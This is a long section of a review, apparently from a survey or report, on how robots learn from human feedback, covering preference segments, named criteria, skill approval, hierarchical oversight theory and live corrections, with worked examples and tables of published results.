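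A script that knew the best policy, rather than a person, marked the segments in these experiments, both on the grid and in a simulated task of placing an object on a table. Some tests added errors to the script's labels, and trusting the labels less helped when 40% of them were noisy. But a person's errors may not be random. If a robot grasps a glass by its wet rim and the glass later slips, the person will probably mark the slip and may include the earlier grasp in a good segment. The method will then treat that label as evidence that the grasp was the best possible action.

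### Using a demonstration or a written reward

A learner can also look for the important steps by comparing a run with an example of the task done well. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard reward model gave nearly the same score to every step in a segment. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only a modest difference between the total scores of the two segments being compared, so training does little to make the model pick out the decisive steps.

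Their method finds, for each step, the most similar combination of situation and action in an expert demonstration. If the distance to it is $d_t$, the step gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. The weighted sum of the step rewards then replaces the ordinary sum in the Bradley–Terry formula.

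With one demonstration and 100 preference labels, the method had a higher success rate on six of eight simulated tasks than any of five methods that learned from preferences alone. The largest gain was in closing a box, where it succeeded 46.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best of the others. Success rates often varied by about 15 percentage points between repetitions. The demonstration, which the other methods didn't have, came from a trained policy rather than a person.

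The weights favour steps that resemble the expert's, so the step at fault can get little weight. Suppose two steps are 0.1 from the demonstration, and a third, in which the robot knocks a glass, is at a distance of 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, the weights are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. If the person rejects this segment, training lowers the scores of the two expert-like steps much more than that of the knock. Other comparisons may correct this, but a method for teaching limits would need to give the knock the most weight.

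The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learns a correction to a hand-written reward formula. Suppose the formula gives the table robot a point for each object that leaves the tabletop. A run that sweeps twenty objects onto the floor gets 20 points, and one that carries twelve to the tub gets 12. If the person prefers the second run, the correction could add more than 8 points to it or subtract more than 8 from the first. Adding points would leave the reward for sweeping intact, so the method favours subtracting them from the rejected run. It also favours leaving the scores unchanged where the formula already ranks the runs as the person does.

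This is a sensible way to assign fault when the reward formula's main flaw is that it rewards bad behaviour. The method finds such behaviour by comparing runs from a policy that maximises the current reward with runs from a trusted reference policy. On simulated tasks known for misleading rewards, it needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. However, the labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula itself, so the experiments couldn't show whether judging whole runs protects the method when people choose in some other way.

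### Leaving the segment whole

If the scores for single steps are unreliable, a learner can avoid using them. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, point out that training checks only the total for a segment, but the policy normally learns from the score of each step. Their method trains a model of the advantage on comparisons between segments, then uses only the segment's total $A(\tau)$ to teach the policy. The policy learns to imitate recorded segments, and every step in a segment counts with the same weight,

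$$w(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

The policy copies only the best segments when $\lambda$ is small and nearly all segments when it is large. In the simulated-arm tests, the researchers set $\lambda$ so that the equivalent of about 10% of the segments contributed to the update.

Across ten tasks with 500 comparisons each, the method succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 63–67% for versions that used the same kind of model to weight single steps. The researchers also trained the model on 64-step segments and then cut these into shorter pieces to teach the policy. Shorter pieces made the result depend more on how the model had divided the credit among the steps, and success fell from 78.2% with all 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

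Simulated experts supplied most of the preferences, but ten people from outside the research team also labelled 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. For opening a door, the better version of the method succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. For pressing a button, the figures were 57% and 55%, too close to show which method was better. All the tests used simulated robots.

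The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. If the table robot clears the table well but burns a guest once, a policy trained on the whole run must either copy the burn along with everything else or lose the good work. The method avoids relying on unreliable step scores, but it doesn't identify which action in the run was bad.

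### Comparing runs on named criteria

Judging a whole run is hard partly because an overall verdict mixes several judgements. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. People may find it hard to say which run is better overall, but they can easily say which was more hygienic and which handled the toast better.

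In this method, people watch two complete runs side by side and compare them separately on criteria such as speed, hygiene or the quality of a fold. A reward model receives the name of a criterion along with the images and learns to predict the choices for that criterion. Its score for a run is

$$r(\tau, \ell) = \sum_{i} g(o_1, \dots, o_i, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the name of the criterion and $o_1, \dots, o_i$ are the observations so far. Because each term includes the earlier observations, the model can in principle take account of the dirty cloth. In practice it saw only a sample of small images from each run, so it could miss a brief contact.

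The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded runs when given their scores on every criterion. After training, a user can ask for high scores. The tests used a real robot arm and human preferences, with 20 attempts per method on each task.

| Task | Imitation only | One overall preference | Named criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 15% | 10% | 70% |
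| Folding shorts | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 33% | 19% | 81% |

The people who gave overall preferences provided about as many labels as those who used criteria, except for folding shorts, where matching the number would have taken too long. The number of labels therefore doesn't explain most of the difference. The cube task favours named criteria because it tests whether a user can direct the robot to a particular bowl, which an overall preference can't express. Without that task, the averages are still 73% for criteria and 39% for overall preferences. But in a simulated task of putting two objects in the right boxes, the scores were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

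For the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of runs and used 41 different names for their criteria. Each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall preference, since people could watch a pair once and answer several questions about it. With about five judgements per pair, each pair took nearly three times as long as an overall preference would. People wrote their own criteria only for the toast task. The researchers chose the criteria in advance for the other three tasks on the real robot.

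Naming criteria also helped the model find the moments that mattered. In a recording of the robot setting a table, the scores for the plates, cup and cutlery changed around when the robot placed them. A model trained on overall preferences gave a large reward near the end, at a point where the robot completed no major part of the task. This is one example, and its criteria came close to naming parts of the run because they included the placement of each object. A broad criterion such as carefulness would help the model less.

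Scoring each criterion separately also keeps speed from automatically making up for poor hygiene, as it would if both were combined into a single return. But the user asks for scores relative to the average of the recordings. If every recorded run was unhygienic, a run could get a high hygiene score and still be one that nobody would accept.

### Giving a reason for the choice

A reward model may also find the right moment but link the fault to the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a large box. If the large box is red and the small one is blue in every comparison, colour predicts the choices as well as size does. The model may then score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

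Their method adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, $\psi$, and another network turns the run into a list of the same length, $\phi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

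Training makes the first part explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both runs' scores, so that colour can't account for the preference.

The researchers tested this by swapping the colours of two cubes after training. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, an ordinary reward model ranked 54% of the new pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing, compared with 82% for the strict version. The strict version still reached 78% when only a quarter of the training choices came with a reason, so people might need to explain only some of their choices.

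Programs generated all the preferences and reasons, and the robots were simulated. In the cube tests, the reason was always relevant and correct. A person might give the first reason that comes to mind, or leave out one that seems too obvious to mention. The method would then push the model away from features that did affect the choice.

The method also has trouble with faults that depend on the order of steps, because it describes a run by adding up descriptions of each step, and the total is the same in any order. The person could explain that the cloth was dirty, but unless the observations record this, the model couldn't connect that reason to anything in its description of the run.

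## Judging skills and subgoals instead of movements

A person reading a list of the robot's decisions (pick up the cloth, wipe the floor, wipe the plate) would easily notice the dirty cloth. A robot can supply such a list if its policy has two levels. The high level observes the scene every few seconds and chooses either a *skill*, a named stretch of behaviour such as "grasp the cup", or a *subgoal*, an intermediate state such as "the cup is in the tub". The low level turns that choice into motor commands.

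Suppose there are fifteen objects on the table, and the robot uses one skill to pick up each object and another to put it in the tub. The four-minute run contains 30 choices, each covering 400 commands. A person who takes four seconds per choice can judge the run in two minutes, and a hundred runs in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Comparing clips took almost nine hours for the same hundred tables.

When Amodei and colleagues suggested this arrangement in 2016, they noted that it also helps when the person gives very few rewards. The low level can still learn from frequent rewards, because the high level gives it an artificial one for carrying out each choice.

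Some recent robots already work from a list of skills. The planner in *Cortex* (2026) must pick exactly one skill from a list at each decision, and it keeps a short written summary of what the robot has completed. The summary could record that the robot had wiped the floor, but it might not record a stain on the cloth, because the planner is instructed to leave out low-level visual details.

### Approving a skill before the robot performs it

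SEED, the method in *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), gives the robot skills such as picking, placing and pushing, each with parameters for where to act. The robot proposes a skill and its parameters, and carries out the proposal only if a person approves it. The person sees a camera image with a red dot at the proposed position and a green bar for the gripper's orientation. In one example, the robot proposes to pick up a broom, but the person rejects the proposal because the dot is too far from the handle.

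The person's answer is a number $H$, equal to +1 for a good choice and −1 for a bad one. A network learns to predict this number from the situation $s$, the skill $a$ and its parameters $x$, by minimising

$$\left(\hat H(s, a, x) - H\right)^2.$$

Other networks then learn to choose the skills and parameters with the highest predicted approval. Most early proposals are bad, so once some have been approved, training uses equal numbers of approved and rejected examples.

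The researchers tested SEED on two simulated tasks and three tasks with a real arm. The arm had to sweep a toy into a dustpan with a broom, put a toy in a drawer and close it, and cook a hot dog by putting a skillet on a stove, a sausage in the skillet and then the sausage in a bun. They compared SEED mainly with two older methods, TAMER and MAPLE-aff. In TAMER, a person judges every motor command. MAPLE-aff has skills but no human judge, and learns from the task's own reward plus a hand-written bonus for acting near relevant objects.

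With the same number of human judgements, SEED learned all three real tasks, while TAMER never completed any of them. The researchers ran MAPLE-aff only on the first part of the hot dog task, picking up the skillet, because continuing seemed unsafe. MAPLE-aff succeeded once in 250 skill choices, compared with an average of nine times for SEED. Hiranaka and colleagues present this on a poster as a success rate nine times higher, but a single MAPLE-aff success is weak evidence for that ratio.

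They also counted safety violations, meaning events that damaged something and required the emergency stop, or that ruined the task and required a manual reset.

| Task | SEED, per skill | MAPLE-aff, per skill | TAMER, per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 1.11% | 8.50% | 0.25% |
| Toy in drawer | 0.40% | 1.19% | 0.26% |
| Hot dog | 0.51% | 3.54% | 0.49% |

TAMER's figures look low only because they are measured per command, and one skill covers about 100 commands. If violations were independent, a 0.25% chance of a violation per command would mean about a 22% chance of at least one over 100 commands.

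This is good evidence that approving skills can work, but it comes from very few people. One person trained the robot on each real task twice, and the second attempt went much better, so the trainers were learning too. In simulation, a script gave the feedback. The comparison with TAMER doesn't isolate the effect of judging larger units, because SEED started with working skills and TAMER had to learn every movement. The count of human judgements also leaves out the work of building those skills.

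### Where the skills come from

A skill needs a meaningful name before anyone can approve it in advance. *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) taught a simulated kitchen robot skills from recordings, half expert and half random. The robot represented each ten-command skill as a list of numbers that means nothing to a person, who would have to watch the skill to judge it. The method used 120 labels to separate good recordings from random ones, then 300 to 1,000 comparisons to learn most tasks. Without the 120 labels, it solved none of its six tasks. A script provided all the labels.

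In more recent work, people help make the skills. In *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (2025), a user describes a skill, such as stacking blocks, and a language model writes a program for it. The user accepts the result, rejects it or explains what to change, and tests it with several requirements. The robot then keeps the skill for use in longer tasks. This lets a person judge how a skill works as well as when the robot should use it.

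Engineers can also train a separate neural network for each skill. *ConceptTree* (2026) does this with demonstrations and human corrections, and reports that a skill can reach a success rate above 90% after about an hour of training on the real robot.

### Asking permission for every subgoal

A person could keep approving the robot's choices after training. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, begin by considering a robot that asks permission for every subgoal. They claim that this guarantees the robot never pursues a harmful subgoal, which is true only if the person recognises the harm.

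They also raise an objection to it themselves. If a household robot asks for permission every 30 seconds while making dinner, it saves its owner little effort. The table robot would be worse, since it would ask every eight seconds.

The remedy is to ask only about subgoals that could be harmful. A model gives each subgoal a *criticality* between 0 and 1, and the robot asks when the number is above a threshold. Smashing a laptop with a hammer should score high because of the verb and the value of the object. Adding detergent to a salad should also score high, because detergent is dangerous. Adding detergent to the laundry might score high for the same reason, but then the owner only has to answer one unnecessary question.

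To set the threshold, people label a set of actions by whether they would want the robot to ask first. The designer then chooses the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need permission. Even on those examples, the robot would go ahead without asking for one in twenty of the actions that need permission.

Spielberg and Azaria don't specify a model or report an experiment. Their sketch scores the words of a command, which is a weakness because the danger often lies in the situation. In their example, a command to put a baby on a balcony contains no dangerous word but could do great harm in freezing weather. They suggest that owners list people and objects that the robot must always ask about. That would protect the baby, but owners wouldn't think to list plates in case the cloth was dirty.

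*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives this idea some theoretical support. It proves that minimal oversight can be compatible with safety guarantees when the person's and the system's interests are related in certain ways.

### When nobody can judge the whole run

If a person approves only the high level's choices, the low level is left unsupervised. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) studies the case where a person supervises both levels but can't judge anything long.

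In their model, the high level chooses $H_h$ subgoals, and the low level takes $H_l$ steps toward each one. The run therefore has $H_h \times H_l$ steps, but the person can reliably judge a sequence of at most $\max(H_h, H_l)$. With 100 subgoals of 100 steps each, the run has 10,000 steps, and the person can judge either the plan of 100 subgoals or the 100 steps taken toward one of them.

This shortens each judgement but doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. In Yan and Lipton's algorithm for numerical ratings, the person rates every stretch of low-level behaviour, so they would still look at all 10,000 steps of each run, 100 at a time. The theory is therefore more relevant to runs that are too long to judge in one go than to runs with too many steps to judge at all.

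### The bonus for reaching a subgoal

A low-level policy that cares only about its own stretch can leave the next one in trouble. The table robot might earn full marks for carrying a glass smoothly, then stop with its arm wedged behind the tub. Yan and Lipton prevent this by adding a large bonus at the end of the stretch if the robot has reached its subgoal. The reward for a stretch becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{H_l} r_j + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{subgoal reached}], \qquad \kappa = \max(2H_hH_l,\ C),$$

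where each ordinary reward $r_j$ is between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets counts as 1 if the robot reached the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ is large enough that the best-scoring policy always reaches it. In the example, the bonus is at least 20,000, while the ordinary rewards in a stretch add up to at most 100.

The bonus also helps the high level learn. While the low level is still improving, the same high-level choice can lead to different results as training continues, which *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) identifies as a cause of unstable training. Yan and Lipton's algorithm does not have to track these changes because it plans as if the robot will reach every subgoal, and the bonus trains the low level to reach them.

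If the robot reaches every subgoal, each stretch starts where planned, and a loss in one doesn't affect the next. Suppose the robot loses 1 point out of 100 in every stretch. Over 100 stretches it loses 100 points out of 10,000, which is still 1%.

A missed subgoal is more serious because it can spoil the rest of the run. The bonus is large enough to cover this, since missing it costs the low level more than the rest of the run could be worth. Yan and Lipton can therefore bound the learning regret of the whole robot by adding up terms for the separate subtasks:

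$$\text{total learning regret} \lesssim \sum_{\text{subtasks}} \left(\text{learning regret in the subtask} + H_hH_l\sqrt{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of times the robot has tried the subtask, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The regret in a subtask includes any bonuses it missed. With a standard learning algorithm for the subtasks, the total over $K$ runs grows as $\sqrt{K}$. The average loss per run then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so it halves when the robot practises four times as much.

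The theorem guarantees that misses become rarer with practice, but their losses add up and can still be large. Even a 1% chance of missing each subgoal compounds over 100 subgoals.

### Ratings and comparisons

With numerical ratings, the person never has to judge the plan. The ratings for a stretch add up to its value, and because they all use the same scale, the high level can compare the values of different subgoals.

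Comparing two ways of doing the same job doesn't put different jobs on a common scale. Suppose carrying a glass is worth 9 points if the robot does it carefully and 8 if it doesn't, while wiping the table is worth 3 or 2. If the values were swapped, so that carrying was worth 3 or 2 and wiping 9 or 8, a person comparing two ways of carrying, or two ways of wiping, would give the same answers, because the difference would still be one point. The robot therefore can't learn from these answers which job matters more.

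Yan and Lipton prove that, for any deterministic method of learning the high level, there is a task where such comparisons leave a loss that doesn't shrink as people make more of them. The person may then also have to compare plans, and there are two ways to ask for these comparisons.

A person can judge each plan by how well it would work with the robot's present abilities. If the table robot often drops glasses, a plan to carry three at once is a bad one. To judge this way, the person needs to know how well the robot currently carries out subgoals and keep up as it improves. Alternatively, the person can judge how good each plan would be if the robot carried out every subgoal perfectly. That is easier to imagine, but it might lead the person to favour carrying three glasses at once long before the robot can do it.

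The theory puts a price on the easier question. With $N_l$ comparisons of low-level behaviour and $N_h$ comparisons of plans, the loss shrinks at the rate

$$N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2} \quad \text{for present abilities, and} \quad N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2} \quad \text{for perfect execution.}$$

Halving the first term takes four times as many low-level comparisons in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second. Yan and Lipton find it better not to ask about plans at all if the low-level comparisons already cover everything the reward depends on.

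Yan and Lipton illustrate these theorems with essay writing and report no robot experiments. The high level chooses the arguments, the low level writes each one out, and a person who can't reliably rate the whole essay rates the parts. Essays suit the assumptions unusually well because people know how to outline them and a writer can nearly always finish a paragraph, whereas a robot may fail to pick up a glass.

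### Are the subgoals good, and can the robot reach them?

Yan and Lipton assume that somebody can supply good subgoals. Their guarantee compares the robot with the best policy that uses those subgoals, so even a perfect learner can't make up for bad ones. If every subgoal is to put one object in the tub, the table robot will never discover that it can carry five plates in a stack. Given several sets of subgoals, the robot could learn which set works best, but somebody would still have to propose the sets.

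How much a learner gains from dividing a task into parts depends on the task. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks in which a learner that knows the right division avoids a loss that grows exponentially with the number of steps between two important decisions. But it gives other examples in which the task fits a division into parts, yet a learner that uses the division inevitably loses an amount proportional to the length of the run.

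The assumption that the robot can reach every subgoal is harder to defend. If each skill succeeded 90% of the time, a rate *ConceptTree* reports exceeding, and failures were independent, the table robot would complete 30 skills without a failure only 4% of the time. At 99% per skill, it would do so 74% of the time. The robot can retry a failed grasp, but it can't repair a glass it has broken. In *ConceptTree*, the arm returns to a standard position after every skill, mainly so that it doesn't block the camera. This also makes the start of each skill more predictable, but it adds movement.

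People may also choose subgoals that are too ambitious. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *MENTOR*, had people or a script compare possible subgoals for simulated robots. They point out that people might favour subgoals close to the final goal, which a robot can't reach early in training. Their method therefore limits how far away a subgoal may be, raising the limit when the low-level policy succeeds often and lowering it when the policy fails.

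Distance here means the estimated number of steps, because straight-line distance can be misleading. In one test, the goal was in the room above the starting room, but the successful route went through the two rooms to the left. The method also counts any subgoal the robot failed to reach as far away, so the high level doesn't treat it as easy to reach.

In one test, training took about 3,500 runs without feedback and about 1,800 with ten comparisons every 100 runs, or about 180 comparisons in all. In most experiments, a script judged the comparisons instead of a person. People disagreed with the script on 10–20% of pairs, and the researchers trained only once per task with human answers, so it remains unclear how well the method works when people make mistakes.

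### An acceptable choice carried out unacceptably

Suppose the table robot is holding a hot casserole dish and proposes to put it on the sideboard. The person sees a red dot in a clear space there and approves. The robot then moves the dish in a straight line, over a guest's shoulder and against the side of their neck. The choice was acceptable and the dish ended up in the right place, but the way the robot moved it was unacceptable.

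SEED could make this mistake. Its skills move the gripper in straight lines between a few points, and its display marks where the skill will act but not what the arm will pass on the way. More generally, approving a skill by name is enough only if it doesn't matter how the robot performs it, or if somebody has already checked that every way the robot might perform it is acceptable.

Hiranaka and colleagues' robot was supposed to carry out only approved skills, but violations still occurred in their experiments, which suggests that the gap between choice and execution matters in practice. At the hot dog task's rate of 0.51% per choice, a run with 30 independent choices would have a 14% chance of at least one violation. The rate per skill performed would be higher if the count of choices included rejected ones. However, the paper doesn't separate bad execution from choices the person should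 have rejected, so the violations don't measure the gap itself.

One remedy is to include how the robot will move in the choice it offers. The robot could propose "carry the dish around the table", with the route drawn on the image. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) takes a similar approach to preferences about how a robot performs a task whose objective it already knows. The robot asks the user questions, such as whether it should put fruit on the table before fetching the remaining dishes. This approach works for anything the planner can express, but every added detail gives the person more to check, and approving details as fine as the grip force for each glass would be tedious.

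Another remedy is to rate the low level, as Yan and Lipton do. Their model does count how the robot performs a subtask, but the bonus for finishing it counts for much more. Suppose the safe route with the casserole earns all 100 ordinary points and reaches the subgoal 99% of the time, while the route over the guest earns none and always reaches it. With a bonus of 20,000, their scores are

$$100 + 0.99 \times 20{,}000 = 19{,}900 \quad \text{and} \quad 0 + 20{,}000 = 20{,}000,$$

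so the robot will learn to go over the guest. A designer could avoid this by including the guest's safety in the subgoal, so that a dish that arrives after burning somebody doesn't earn the bonus. But the designer would then have to list the limits in advance for every skill, which brings back the difficulty of writing rewards by hand.

### Letting the teacher define the segments

The person teaching the robot can also decide where one subgoal ends and the next begins. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 people, nine of whom had never interacted with a robot. Each person taught an arm to move a carton from a box to a supermarket shelf. The arm could hold the carton only from above at the box and only from the side at the shelf, so it had to put the carton on a table and grasp it again.

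People taught the robot by moving its arm with their hands. In one method they demonstrated the whole task continuously, and in the other they marked key points while demonstrating, which divided the task into segments. This let them have the robot repeat the segments that worked, stop it at a key point and demonstrate the rest again. In both methods, people could also correct the robot while it moved.

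Ten people did better with segments, five with the whole task, and one equally well with both. The reported success rates were 65.5 for segments and 51.1 for the whole task, but scores did not differ significantly across all users (*p* = 0.98). Errors occurred in 55% of trials with segments and 76% with the whole task. Movements were smoother with segments and took about the same time. The study was too small to settle whether segments help people teach better.

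Eight people preferred demonstrating the task in segments, six preferred demonstrating it all at once, and two liked both. Demonstrating it all at once was less physically tiring. People who liked segments said they could correct one part without losing the rest, and one compared this to saving their work. Many people using the whole-task method carried on to the end of the task whenever they corrected something, although a short correction would have been enough. Three people found it hard to decide where to put key points, but on average people didn't find segments more mentally demanding.

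The key points often matched the researchers' own division of the task, which participants hadn't seen. For one demonstration, Ajanović and colleagues compared the key points with an automatic method that grouped nearby positions. The method put parts of fetching the carton and parts of placing it on the shelf in the same segment, because the arm passed through similar places during both. A person judging that segment would have had to judge two different actions at once.

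A key point set by hand also meets part of the reachability assumption, since the arm has already been there. But the learned policy in this study had no camera, and its only inputs were the arm's position, the state of the gripper and the time. If someone moved the carton after the lesson, the arm could still reach every key point and close its gripper without grasping the carton.

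## Correcting the robot while it moves

When people compare clips or approve skills, they answer when a program asks. Someone watching the table robot live can react at any time, for example when a glass starts to tip. The learner has to infer which steps a reaction refers to and what it means when the person doesn't react.

### Pressing a button for good or bad

TAMER, which Hiranaka and colleagues compared with SEED, is an early method of this kind. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people watch a simulated task and press one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER learns from these key presses to predict the feedback $\hat H(s,a)$ that action $a$ would get in situation $s$, and it chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, because it relies on the person to consider an action's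 long-term effects before pressing a key.

People react late, however. In one of the tasks, a simulated car rocked back and forth to get out of a valley and took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so the action that a person had in mind was over before they pressed. Knox and Stone assumed that each press was aimed at a single step. They gave every recent step a share of the credit equal to the chance that it was the target:

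$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

where the step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, and $f$ describes how long people take to react. For the car, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, the credit is:

| Step | Time before the press | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s | 0 |
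| Second latest | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

Suppose the model predicts feedback of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the three steps that get credit. Weighted by credit, its prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2. If the person presses "good", worth 1, the error is 0.8. Training then raises the predictions for those steps, with more weight on the two that have more credit.

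For the table robot, the same window would cover 20 steps, each given 5% of the credit. This ties the feedback to far fewer steps than rating a whole run does, but it depends on the person reacting quickly. If they take two seconds to decide that the robot tilted a plate too far, the criticism will be applied to steps 1.4 to 1.8 seconds after the tilt, when the robot may already be levelling the plate.

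Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, where the actions were slow enough to judge individually. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning programs in the comparison had learned little or nothing by that point. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In the car task, which 19 people taught, TAMER was also ahead early on, but a well-tuned program without a teacher caught up after about five attempts. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks where it takes far more numbers to describe the situation.

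### Taking over the controls

Rating an action "bad" doesn't show the robot what to do instead. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues argue in *From Evaluating to Teaching* that teachers should be able to control a robot when necessary as well as evaluate it. Their example is a robot that tutors children and has 655 possible actions. Over 25 sessions, totalling about an hour and a half of teaching, a teacher selected the robot's actions or stopped ones it proposed. When the robot later worked alone, it used a similar mix of actions. The study had only one teacher and its final results were still unpublished, but a robot like this shouldn't learn by trying actions on children and waiting for a bad score.

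Suppose the table robot lowers its gripper too fast toward a wine glass. The person takes over with a joystick, lifts the arm and brings it in slowly from the side. The learner can infer that the person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in the same situation. It can also infer from the person's stepping in that something had gone wrong shortly before.

The robot can't infer from a takeover that the person's action was the best one. Somebody who grabs the controls in a hurry may only move the arm away from the glass. The person may also be wrong about the danger, and the recording won't show this because the takeover prevents whatever would have happened. The overseer in Saunders and colleagues' work could also prevent harm, but the main aim there was to learn which actions to block.

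### What silence means

In most steps the person does nothing. That could mean that they approve, that they aren't paying attention, or that they have seen a problem and haven't reacted yet. Each reading gives the learner a different training signal:

| Reading of silence | Signal for the steps without a reaction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Good | The robot copies faults that the person missed |
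| Inattention | None | The robot learns nothing from good behaviour that nobody praises |
| Slow reaction | Bad for the steps just before a reaction | The robot avoids harmless steps if the window is too long |

How far silence should count as approval depends on how often the person would have reacted to a fault. Let $g$ be the share of short stretches of behaviour that are fine, and $d$ the chance that the person reacts to one that isn't. If they never interrupt a good stretch, then

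$$P(\text{fine} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)(1-d)}.$$

With $g$ = 0.9, silence from a person who catches 95% of faults raises the chance that a stretch was fine from 90% to 99.4%. If they catch half, it rises to 94.7%. For a fault they can't see, such as a gripper squeezing too hard, $d$ is zero and the chance stays at 90%. Using a single value of $d$ for every kind of fault would therefore be a mistake, because the robot would become most confident that its actions were fine when their faults were ones nobody notices.

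TAMER makes no update when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may be satisfied and have stopped training. With the tutoring robot, by contrast, the teacher saw each proposed action and the robot carried it out automatically unless she stopped it, so doing nothing counted as permission.

A person's reaction time matters even when the learner otherwise treats silence as approval. If the person takes over the table robot 0.6 seconds after a mistake, the robot has already taken 30 more steps. A learner that copies everything before the takeover will copy the mistake and those 30 steps. Treating the last ten seconds before the takeover as suspect would include the moment when the robot grasped a glass by its wet rim, which later made it slip, but also several hundred steps that were probably harmless.

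### Takeovers as preferences

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a comparison between the person's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the robot was about to take. The robot also learns from a reward of 1, given when an image classifier detects that the task is finished. A network called a *critic* uses this reward to learn to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

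Takeovers add a second term to the policy's training:

$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert a - a_p\rVert - \lVert a - a_w\rVert\right),$$

where $a$ is the policy's current action. Making this smaller moves the policy toward the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate $\beta(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly. In situations where someone took over, training moves the gate toward

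$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,a))}},$$

so the person's influence shrinks once the robot has found something that the critic rates more highly. Where nobody took over, training pushes the gate toward zero. The method thus treats silence as a lack of information about what the person prefers, and leaves those situations to the task reward.

If the critic assigns the person's action a value of 0.8 and the robot's 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the value of the robot's action later rises to 0.9, the target falls only to 0.48. Because the total reward is at most 1, the values presumably lie between 0 and 1. The target would then stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so the person's influence would vary but never disappear.

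Mo and colleagues tested the method on a real arm made by Franka, with a person correcting it through a 3D mouse. The arm had to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand. These are the success rates after training, with nobody intervening:

| Method | How it uses takeovers | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's actions | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the experience for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
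| SILRI | Does reinforcement learning while staying close to a copy of the person | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | Learns values from them and ignores the task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP* | Uses them to adjust the critic only | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | Treats them as gated preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL has a clear lead only on the ball. On the sandbag it succeeded 68% of the time and SILRI 66%, which is practically a tie. The gap widened in a further test, where the person's corrections only moved the arm to a safe area instead of bringing it close to the path it should take. OHP-RL's success on the sandbag fell to 52% and SILRI's to 30%. This supports treating a takeover as better than what the robot was doing instead of as the exact action to copy, especially when the person can spot trouble but can't steer an arm well.

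The evidence for the gate's formula is weaker. On the bell task, a version with a gate target of 0.5 wherever someone had taken over succeeded every time, as the full method did, but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. A version with the gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere succeeded 76% of the time.

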